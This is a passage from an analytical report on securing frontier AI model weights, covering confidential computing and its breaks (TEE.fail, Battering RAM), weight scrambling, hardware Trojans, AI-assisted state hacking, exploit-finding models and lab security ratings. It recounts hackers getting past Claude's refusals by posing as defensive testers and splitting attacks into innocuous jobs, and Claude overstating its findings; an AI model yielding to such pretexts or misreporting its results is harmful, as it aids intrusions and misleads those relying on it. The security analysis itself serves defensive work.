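*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap by keeping the readable weights in a protected part of the hardware called a *trusted execution environment*. RAND requires it from SL4 upwards to hide the weights from the machine's operator. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among the field's priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have backed the idea, but Gekker and colleagues see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services.

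### From start-up to the first answer

An AI server combines an ordinary processor with several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Confidential computing has to protect both, as well as the links between them. Intel and AMD sell the protection for the processor, under the names TDX and SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA sells it for the GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the process, which has four main steps:

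1. **Measured start-up.** The GPU runs only built-in software that NVIDIA has digitally signed. The processor sets up a *confidential virtual machine*, a sealed-off section of the server with encrypted memory. It also records a *measurement* of the software it loads there, a short code that changes if anyone changes the software.
2. **Attestation.** The machine proves what state it is in. The GPU signs a report about itself with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory and that no software can read. The processor supplies a signed report of its own.
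3. **Release of the key.** A checking service compares both reports with known good values. If they match, the developer sends the decryption key to the confidential virtual machine.
4. **Decryption.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPUs, which hold them in a part of their memory that the rest of the server cannot access.

The check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual answers. A server running altered software would fail the check and never receive the key.

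Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is secure. If the approved program has a flaw that lets outsiders run commands, as Albania's document server did, an attacker can use that flaw to enter the protected area. Gekker and colleagues note that such systems rely on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights in a GPU's memory are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that they are. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that the weights are unencrypted there and that only access controls protect them, because encrypting this memory would slow down every calculation. Jain and colleagues are probably right, since Asad and Grunseid's own breakdown of what the system encrypts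 includes the links and the commands but not the GPU's memory.

Outsiders struggle to settle such questions because NVIDIA keeps most of the design secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, relied on intercepted messages between the system's components to work out how it operates.

### What the protection costs in speed

Estimates of the slowdown range from 1% to about 40%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) tested NVIDIA's H100, an older chip still widely used. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the same chip on Google's cloud. NVIDIA tested newer chips, as did Asad and Grunseid.

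| Test | Chip | Text output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller model | H100 | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, larger model | H100 | 17% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |

Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the drop in speed by the slower speed. Measured against the normal speed, as in the table, the losses are 15% and 17%. Users also waited 22–28% longer for the first word of an answer.

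Most of the variation seems to come from software. Asad and Grunseid found that protection hardly slowed the GPU's arithmetic but raised the time to send it one instruction from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, because the system encrypts every instruction. They then simulated one step of text generation, which required about 181 instructions. Protection made the step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent these one at a time, but only 4% longer when it sent them as a single bundle.

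NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing firm, so both have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed, but the average loss across its 14 tests was about 4%. Chrapek and Copik, at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, found a similar loss on an older chip. A loss of a few per cent therefore looks realistic for a company that tunes its software, and seems worth accepting to keep a cloud provider's staff away from the weights.

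Protecting training adds more overhead, because the GPUs constantly exchange data that the system has to encrypt. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10–13% on a single server with eight GPUs. For a training run that uses $100 million of computing time, that would cost at least $10 million. They did not test several servers working together, so the overhead for a cluster of thousands of chips is unknown. Jain and colleagues add that NVIDIA's protection covers at most one rack of chips, so data travelling between racks needs separate encryption.

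### Tapping the memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated the processor's half of this protection. All three used an *interposer*, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and can record or change the data passing between them.

That data is encrypted, but on these server processors the same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can't read it directly but can notice repeats. By recording how known values look when encrypted, the observer can build a dictionary and use it to recognise secret values. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that an earlier Intel design did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte.

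The first two attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) describes WireTap, by Georgia Tech and Purdue University, as a passive attack that built such a dictionary. Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory requests so that the attacker could read and change protected data. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

TEE.fail, the third attack, matters most for AI because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier study had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

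The attack also requires control of the server's software. The equipment could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. Someone with only a minute's access to the server and no control of its software could not have repeated the attack.

Researchers extracted a secret Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. With this key they could forge attestation reports for any computer. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

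The researchers defeated the check that is supposed to show a GPU is protected, without breaking NVIDIA's GPUs themselves. They combined a forged report for the processor with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, and passed the check while running AI programs with no protection. An AI developer who relied on that check alone could send the decryption key to a thief's machine. A limit on outbound data might not help, because the developer would be delivering the weights on purpose.

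Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel offers an extra integrity check on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. But it told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory, so owners will have the weakness until they replace their machines.

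These experiments show that the protection can be broken with cheap equipment, but not how often anyone does this outside a laboratory. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of real attacks using TEE.fail. This is only mildly reassuring, since a company that trusts its attestation reports might not think to look for an interposer. However, fitting one normally means switching the server off, which an alert operator could investigate.

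### Attackers the makers do not promise to stop

The makers designed these products for locked data centres, where the main danger was a hacker or a dishonest administrator attacking through software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that makers have given up some resistance to physical attack in return for speed. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud provider to guard the building, even though many buy the protection to avoid having to trust the provider.

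Intel and AMD exclude physical access from their threat models, which makes confidential computing a poor fit for the threat from states. A state could get that access through a legal order, by recruiting a technician or by intercepting a server during delivery. A developer who rents servers in a country whose government wants the model should not expect confidential computing to keep that government out.

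The lower price matters little to states, which could already afford a $170,000 tap. It matters more to people with less money who work near the machines. In 2024 RAND estimated that criminal gangs and insiders had at most a 20% chance of breaking into protected hardware. That estimate now looks too low for a data-centre technician who can also change a server's software.

Chuang and colleagues suggest sending secrets only to specific processors that the customer knows are in a secure place. Intel also advises customers to find out who physically controls a machine, and the machine's owner can help prove this during attestation. Either measure should stop someone who sets up a fake server at home, because the customer won't have approved their processor, but a technician could still tap an approved server inside a secure building. Companies therefore still need the guards, cameras and tamper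 checks that RAND recommends.

### Scrambling the weights in chip memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech published in June 2026, is designed to protect weights from an attacker who gets a raw copy of a GPU's memory. Ordinary software stores each layer's weights in long unbroken stretches, roughly in the order the model uses them, so an attacker can more easily work out which numbers belong together.

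CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters their weights across memory in 2-megabyte blocks. The program running the model keeps a map of where the blocks are. CloakLM can reshuffle the blocks from time to time. It also fills the link between processor and GPU with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

The experiments used models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In the main attack, the attacker had the model's architecture and a correct answer to check against. The attacker rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. Each shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the model answered at its normal speed between shuffles. The dummy traffic slowed loading by about a second per gigabyte.

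The attacker in this test tried different orders of the blocks until the model gave the right answer. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. At a billion tries a second, testing them all would take far longer than the age of the universe.

A cleverer attacker might not need to do this. If they could tell whether one block follows another, they could put the 32 blocks in order with at most 992 comparisons (32 × 31). Each block holds about a million 16-bit weights, which may be enough data for statistical patterns to show which block follows which. Jain and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. They aim to make rebuilding a model cost more than training a new one, but an eight-hour test is weak evidence that they succeeded, because a state could spend months on the problem.

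They also simulated an attacker tapping the link to the GPU to copy a small image classifier. They had no physical tapping equipment, so they replayed recorded transfers. Without protection, the attacker copied the classifier perfectly. Shuffling reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, the same as random guessing.

CloakLM depends on the server's operating system being secure, because a hacker with administrator rights there could read the map along with the weights. It therefore offers little protection against intruders like those in Albania, though it could supplement confidential computing if the weights in a GPU's memory are unencrypted.

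### A sealed device for the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution that builds on RAND's 2024 idea of a box that can run a model but cannot export it. Their *secure weight module* would contain a special AI chip with no operating system and only the commands needed to answer requests. One part of its memory would hold the weights, and another would hold the users' inputs and the model's outputs. Fixed circuits would connect the two without ever letting weights into the second part. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything else.

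The device would also erase its secrets if it detected an attempt to open it. Because it would be much simpler than a GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some of its protections work, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Nobody has reported a working module, so there are no test results to compare with those for confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper protection strong enough to resist a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. They think the complete device is probably several years from production. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%.

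Model size is one obstacle. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a 2-terabyte model would need at least 11 chips with that much memory, and the links between them would need protection too. A chip that can perform only today's operations might also be unable to run a model with a new architecture, and a replacement would take years to design and manufacture.

The module would protect only the weights inside it. A company would still need to guard its training machines and its backups, especially since an intruder could destroy the module's copy by triggering the tamper protection. Users could also still distil the model from its answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem. They note that cryptographers spent decades proving that simpler secure devices don't leak their keys, and that no comparable theory exists for AI models.

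### Circuits planted in chips

All these protections depend on the chip doing only what its designer intended. A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious circuit that someone adds during design or manufacture. A state could order a chip factory under its control to add one.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo et al., October 2025) demonstrated a Trojan that leaks weights over Wi-Fi. Each transmission carries one byte of the model, encoded as tiny changes to the standard opening signal that other devices use to synchronise. The intended receiver does not detect the changes, while a modified receiver within Wi-Fi range collects the bytes.

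The Trojan added about 1% more logic to the transmitter's circuits and leaked roughly 3,100 bytes a second. The largest model tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, took just under two hours to leak. When the signal was weak, the thief had to collect nine copies of the model and use the most common value of each bit to correct errors, which would take about 18 hours.

The prototype's circuit board had no room for an AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore demonstrates the hidden radio channel but not the tap on an AI chip's memory. At the prototype's speed, a 2-terabyte model would take 20 years to leak, but a 256-bit decryption key would take only a hundredth of a second. A company following RAND's SL4 would have removed wireless parts from the machines holding its weights, so the more plausible danger for data centres is a Trojan that leaks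 keys through some other channel. The experiment does not show how easily someone could build one.

Finding a planted circuit is difficult. Barbaza and colleagues consider several methods:

- **Taking a chip apart and photographing its layers.** This destroys the chip, and an inspector could easily miss such a small change.
- **Feeding the chip test signals.** This requires a detailed model of the circuit, which buyers rarely have.
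- **Comparing its power use, timing and heat with those of a trusted chip.** The buyer may have no trusted chip, and normal variation can hide a small Trojan.
- **Tracing where sensitive data can flow in the design.** This could reveal a connection between the weights and the transmitter, but only to someone with the design files.

A detector trained on known radio leaks can recognise the type they used, though it might miss a new one.

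A company that designs its own AI chips, as Google does, is better placed than the victim in this study. It can trace data flows through its design before manufacture, then compare photographs of finished chips with that design to look for changes made at the factory. If it checks only a sample of chips, its chance of catching an attack depends on how many the attacker altered. A random sample of 100 chips has a 63% chance of including at least one with the Trojan if 1% of a large supply contains it, but only a 1% chance if one chip in 10,000 does. A state interested in one company's weights could alter just the few chips it needed.

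## Evidence on AI-assisted state hacking

Breaking into a network mostly takes skilled people and time, unlike altering a chip in the factory, which requires government-level access. Since 2025, some state hackers have handed much of the work of breaking into networks to AI models.

### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

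The hackers chose the targets themselves, and their software split each attack into small jobs for many copies of Claude. One copy might map a network while another tested a stolen password. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and only the sustained pattern revealed the campaign.

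In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. From the pace, number and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work in the campaign. The operator accounted for only about 4% of the time spent in that example, but people made a much larger share of the important decisions, since they approved each break-in and decided which data to take.

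Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers. It often overstated what it had found, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check everything. If people do 20% of the work, the same team could in theory attack five times as many targets, but checking false results reduces that gain.

Anthropic could read the hackers' requests, so its account is good evidence that somebody used Claude in this way. The account is also more credible because the misuse was embarrassing to admit, although Anthropic used the case to argue that defenders need AI too. Outside security researchers criticised the report for giving defenders no technical traces to look for, such as server addresses. The report also doesn't name any victims or explain what ties the group to the Chinese government, so readers have only Anthropic's word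 for the attribution.

### Spies, students and criminals in 2026

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which read Microsoft executives' email in 2023. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, defence companies and diplomats in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

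The group's AI agents also checked whether security products recognised its malicious software, and rewrote any that was detected until it passed. This weakens a standard defence, because attackers used to have to spend time and money changing a tool once antivirus companies learned to recognise it. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can respond. Defences that don't depend on recognising the software, such as a cap on outbound data, should hold up better.

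Constant rewriting could also make attacks harder to trace. Investigators tied the attack on Albania to Iran partly through code the hackers had reused, and software that an AI model rewrites may contain fewer such links.

This account is easier to check than the one from 2025 because Anthropic published technical traces this time. Two months earlier, Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods, which reached travellers through hotel Wi-Fi.

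The main Chinese espionage case in Anthropic's report involved a team that included two undergraduates. The team ran AI agents around the clock to search network and security equipment for unknown flaws, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In its own laboratory, the team confirmed several others in an intrusion-detection product. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not say that the government directed it. The state might get the flaws anyway, because Chinese law requires people to report them.

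Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal gang that steals data for ransom, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. That is more than half the size of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. Criminals can therefore move data on that scale out of a company, though probably not out of one that strictly limits outgoing traffic.

In the other case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. According to Anthropic, every attempt to reach the model failed. But the attacker stole access keys to several companies' models from one AI vendor, then used them to run further attacks at the key owners' expense.

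Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Its cases support this for ordinary hacking, but the company picked them because they were notable, so they show what a few individuals can now do but not how many are doing it. They also cover only Claude. If a state runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company can see the requests, so threat reports give only a minimum count of AI-assisted attacks.

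### What Mythos Preview found

Tests can measure a model's hacking skill before anyone misuses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a month of such tests at Anthropic. Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to.

The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked it to find a security flaw. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. A second copy of the model then judged whether the result was real and important. The researchers started each search on a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

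One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an outsider crash any machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, for an average of a few hundred dollars per finding.

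The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, shows how quickly this ability appeared.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Milder crashes, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete control of a program, in the same test | 0 | 10 |

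An up-to-date computer is in less danger than the Firefox result suggests, because Mozilla had already fixed those flaws in the next version. Browsers also run the JavaScript engine in a sandbox, which an attacker still has to escape. But in a separate test, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

It found a flaw in software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared server, but could not turn the flaw into a working attack. If an AI company rents servers, such an attack could let another customer reach the machine that holds the company's weights.

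Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, so outside tests of the model are stronger evidence than the company's own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute also found the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

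A newer version of Mythos then became the first model to complete all the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The institute measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond the faster trend, although The Decoder notes that this may have been a one-time jump.

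A simulation must include a route to the target so that it can be completed. A real network may have no such route, or its staff may notice the intruder partway through. The results therefore show that a model can complete a long sequence of steps, but not how often it would get into a leading AI company. There is now also evidence from outside simulations, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

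Critics of the excitement over Mythos reply that cheaper open-weight models can find many of the same flaws. This is weaker evidence if the models are shown the faulty lines and asked what is wrong with them, because a large program can have millions of lines and finding the faulty ones is most of the work. Still, Anthropic's own Firefox test partly supports the critics. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in that test on its own, and Mythos Preview was far ahead only at turning them into attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about this ability to build complete attacks.

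If the critics are right, Mythos is less special and the world is more dangerous, because a government could download a capable model and use it for hacking without any company monitoring its use.

### More attackers with zero-days

In 2024, RAND's experts estimated that criminal gangs had a 20–40% chance of having direct access to many zero-days, compared with 60–80% for an ordinary state operation. The experts assumed that finding such flaws took rare skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

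A gang with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes could pay for 50 searches like the one on OpenBSD. Most of the results would be little help in breaking into systems, and Anthropic limits Mythos to invited users, so the gang would need a weaker model or stolen access. Even so, RAND's estimate for gangs now looks too low.

A larger supply of zero-days also weakens layered defences, because an attacker is more likely to get through each layer. AI still does not give a gang a state's spies, soldiers or legal powers, and states can use AI too. A government that had money but too few skilled hackers can now attack more targets at once, so it may target companies that once seemed too unimportant to attract its attention.

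In *Cyber chief* (November 2026), the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The centre has access to secret intelligence, which makes the forecast worth taking seriously but impossible for outsiders to check.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use the same models to search for flaws, with the advantage that they can fix what they find. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers so they can repair important software before similar models spread. Anthropic says the model found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks.

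Carlini and colleagues compare this with *fuzzers*, programs that feed other software large amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an essential tool for defenders. The researchers expect AI to benefit defenders more in the long run, but admit that attackers could have the advantage at first.

AI can find software flaws faster than developers fix them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Many of these developers maintain free software and can't handle thousands of reports, so Anthropic paid security professionals to check the most serious ones first. The professionals gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. This suggests the reports are mostly sound, but checking them by hand delays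 repairs.

A defender who fixes most of a program's flaws may still be vulnerable. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender fixes 90, and an attacker independently finds 30. About three of the attacker's flaws will still work. But if both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a defender who searches first may fix every flaw the attacker would find. Leading AI developers have an advantage here because they can use their best models on their own systems before anyone else has access.

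Fixes can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview can turn such known flaws into working attacks. RAND allows two weeks to install fixes at its lowest security level, which is probably too long for a server that faces the internet. But waiting a few days before installing new packages protects a company against poisoned ones. The company therefore needs to treat urgent security fixes differently from routine updates, and to have someone check the urgent ones quickly.

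A more thorough approach is to prove that a whole class of flaws is absent. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs first. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Writing such proofs used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

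Each proof covers only the property it states. One shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they run on a single thread and their input stays below a set size. That proof would not stop a thief with an employee's password. But if developers could prove such properties for the programs that guard the weights, zero-days in those programs would become scarcer again, this time for states too.

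### Undisclosed weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Fixing ordinary software flaws does not remove this danger, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

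Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, not in any one program, and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. They are also unrelated to a theoretical attack on some newer methods that Anthropic published that Monday. The companies now plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

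Nobody has said publicly which methods are weak or how hard an attack would be. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but would not name the methods (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans, so its statement is only partly independent. Two competing companies separately found weaknesses, which is stronger evidence that the weaknesses are real.

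Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies have since confirmed the weaknesses, but nobody has yet publicly shown a practical attack. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects that the people who could explain the danger are keeping quiet. The secrecy also hurts AI developers, because a company that doesn't know which method is weak can't tell which of its systems to fix first.

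The weaknesses are probably in *public-key* methods, but this is an inference from the official advice. Public-key methods let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, or let a company sign its software so that others can check who made it. Connections between machines use them in addition to *symmetric* encryption, in which one secret key both locks and unlocks the data. Stored files usually rely on symmetric encryption. The post-quantum standards replace public-key methods. The NSA also told operators to remove several methods that secure websites and sign software, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), though the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them.

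If it is right, encrypted weights are safer in storage than in transit, provided that the system handing out their decryption keys doesn't rely on a weak method. A state that taps the cable between two data centres could record the encrypted file and decrypt it later. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data for this purpose. A cap on outbound data would not help, because the company is sending the weights itself. The two encryption devices in the draft SL5 standard would not help either if both use the same weak mathematics, because using different suppliers only protects against a flaw in one supplier's product.

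Delay protects model weights more than it protects diplomatic secrets, which may still matter in ten years. A model that takes three years to decrypt will probably be worse than one the thief could by then download for free. The danger is much greater if attackers can exploit the weaknesses within months.

Forged signatures could do damage sooner. An intruder might use them to pass off altered software as approved, or to fake the attestation report a developer checks before sending the decryption key. Some signing keys are fused into the chips, so replacing a weak signature method on those chips could mean replacing the hardware.

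The discoveries give states another reason to steal an unreleased model, since a model that has found such weaknesses might find more. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and restricted access to the findings. A description of a weakness may be only a few pages long, so the findings are much harder to contain than the weights.

Soghoian, citing Reuters, says the NSA has gone further and stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography while it proposes rules for future work. He thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. The companies also argue that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. A halt would at least leave fewer new secrets to steal from the companies. But the existing weaknesses will remain until everyone has replaced the old cryptographic methods, and a state with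 its own capable model can look for them in the meantime.

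## How secure the leading AI companies are now

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Stopping state attackers requires SL4 or SL5, which neither company has reached. Anthropic objects to how RAND made the assessments, but its own published documents support much the same conclusion.

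### The December ratings

According to Faisal, the newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Other outlets repeated the story with small differences. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) places both companies "below" SL3 in the summary but "at or below" it in the article. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the author of the scale, but Anthropic said RAND had carried out the assessments. Faisal describes the scale as covering both theft and tampering, but RAND's levels cover only theft.

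The difference between being "at" SL3 and "just below" it may mean very little. Each level is a long list of measures, and a company that meets all but one is below the level unless it has an equivalent for the missing measure. A company could miss SL3 because it lets safety researchers use tools that read the weights in full, or because intruders can move freely through its network, and outsiders can't tell which from the rating alone.

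Two former American officials criticized the companies' security on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House's National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Mehta, she thinks they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and give fewer employees access, which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could do a lot more". She thinks their spending on security doesn't match the dangers they describe.

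RAND's 2024 study thanks Neuberger for contributing, so her opinion is not fully independent of RAND's. But it also thanks Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, so both sides had some part in developing the scale. Anthropic's narrower objection is that RAND had no access to its internal systems.

That is a good reason to doubt the precise rating. A reviewer without access can read published documents and talk to people who have worked at the company, but can't check whether a particular server has been updated. The rating could be too high or too low, because outsiders miss unpublicised weaknesses as well as unpublicised defences. The objection gives much less reason to doubt the finding that Anthropic could not reliably stop a state, since Anthropic agrees with that finding.

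The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Its estimate may be based on much of the same public information, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

### Which attackers Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic calls its present standard ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Despite the similar name, it is not RAND's SL3. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company says it designed ASL-3 to protect weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly leaves out:

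- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by combining flaws in new ways or recruiting an employee;
- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days;
- "sophisticated insiders".

The term "sophisticated insiders" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers even unskilled engineers if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND designed SL3 partly to stop such people. Anthropic's stated aim therefore falls short of SL3, which fits Rosen's remark.

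Anthropic wrote in February that stopping states and these insiders would take more investment than it had made. In its next risk report, in August, it added that no leading developer was secure enough to stop them. Its admission about its own security is credible because it gains little by making it. Its claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems and its own shortfall looks more normal if they share it.

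### Ten controls and how they fit together

The February report lists ten notable controls, starting with the limits on outbound data. Four of the others make a stolen login less useful. Staff log in with physical security keys and only from company-approved devices, and those with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

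Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on employees' devices, which should block most malicious software. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, and cloud storage rules keep anyone from saving the weights outside the protected area. Anthropic also separates parts of its network and collects activity records in one place, where software checks them for anything unusual.

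These controls depend on each other. At a gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in 33 minutes, so requiring a new login every hour would not stop the theft without a cap on outbound data. A check on network location can also fail. Iranian state hackers connected to the Albanian government's network through its own VPN, and an intruder who did the same at an AI company might appear to be in an approved location, but would still need an approved device and a colleague's approval.

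Anthropic's list of ten notable controls looks like a reasonable defence against a criminal gang. In RAND's scheme, security keys are an SL2 measure and two-person approval for copying is an SL3 measure. None of the ten is among the measures that set SL4 apart, such as confidential computing or purpose-built chips that can't export weights. Anthropic may have some of these SL4 measures, but it would have little reason to leave them off the list.

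Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 and two ISO standards, which are general standards for managing security and AI. Customers often ask suppliers for audits against SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These audits mainly check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, for example by removing former employees' accounts on time. They help guard against carelessness but provide little evidence of how well the controls would withstand an attack by a hundred skilled people working for a year.

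A single rating for a company also doesn't show how protection differs between copies of its models. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as from Anthropic directly, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. Some versions made for the US government ran in Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where every user has a security clearance, but those protections don't extend to commercial copies. The Next Web reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased internal model that it has no plans to sell. A state might want such a model more than any product.

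### What went wrong at Anthropic

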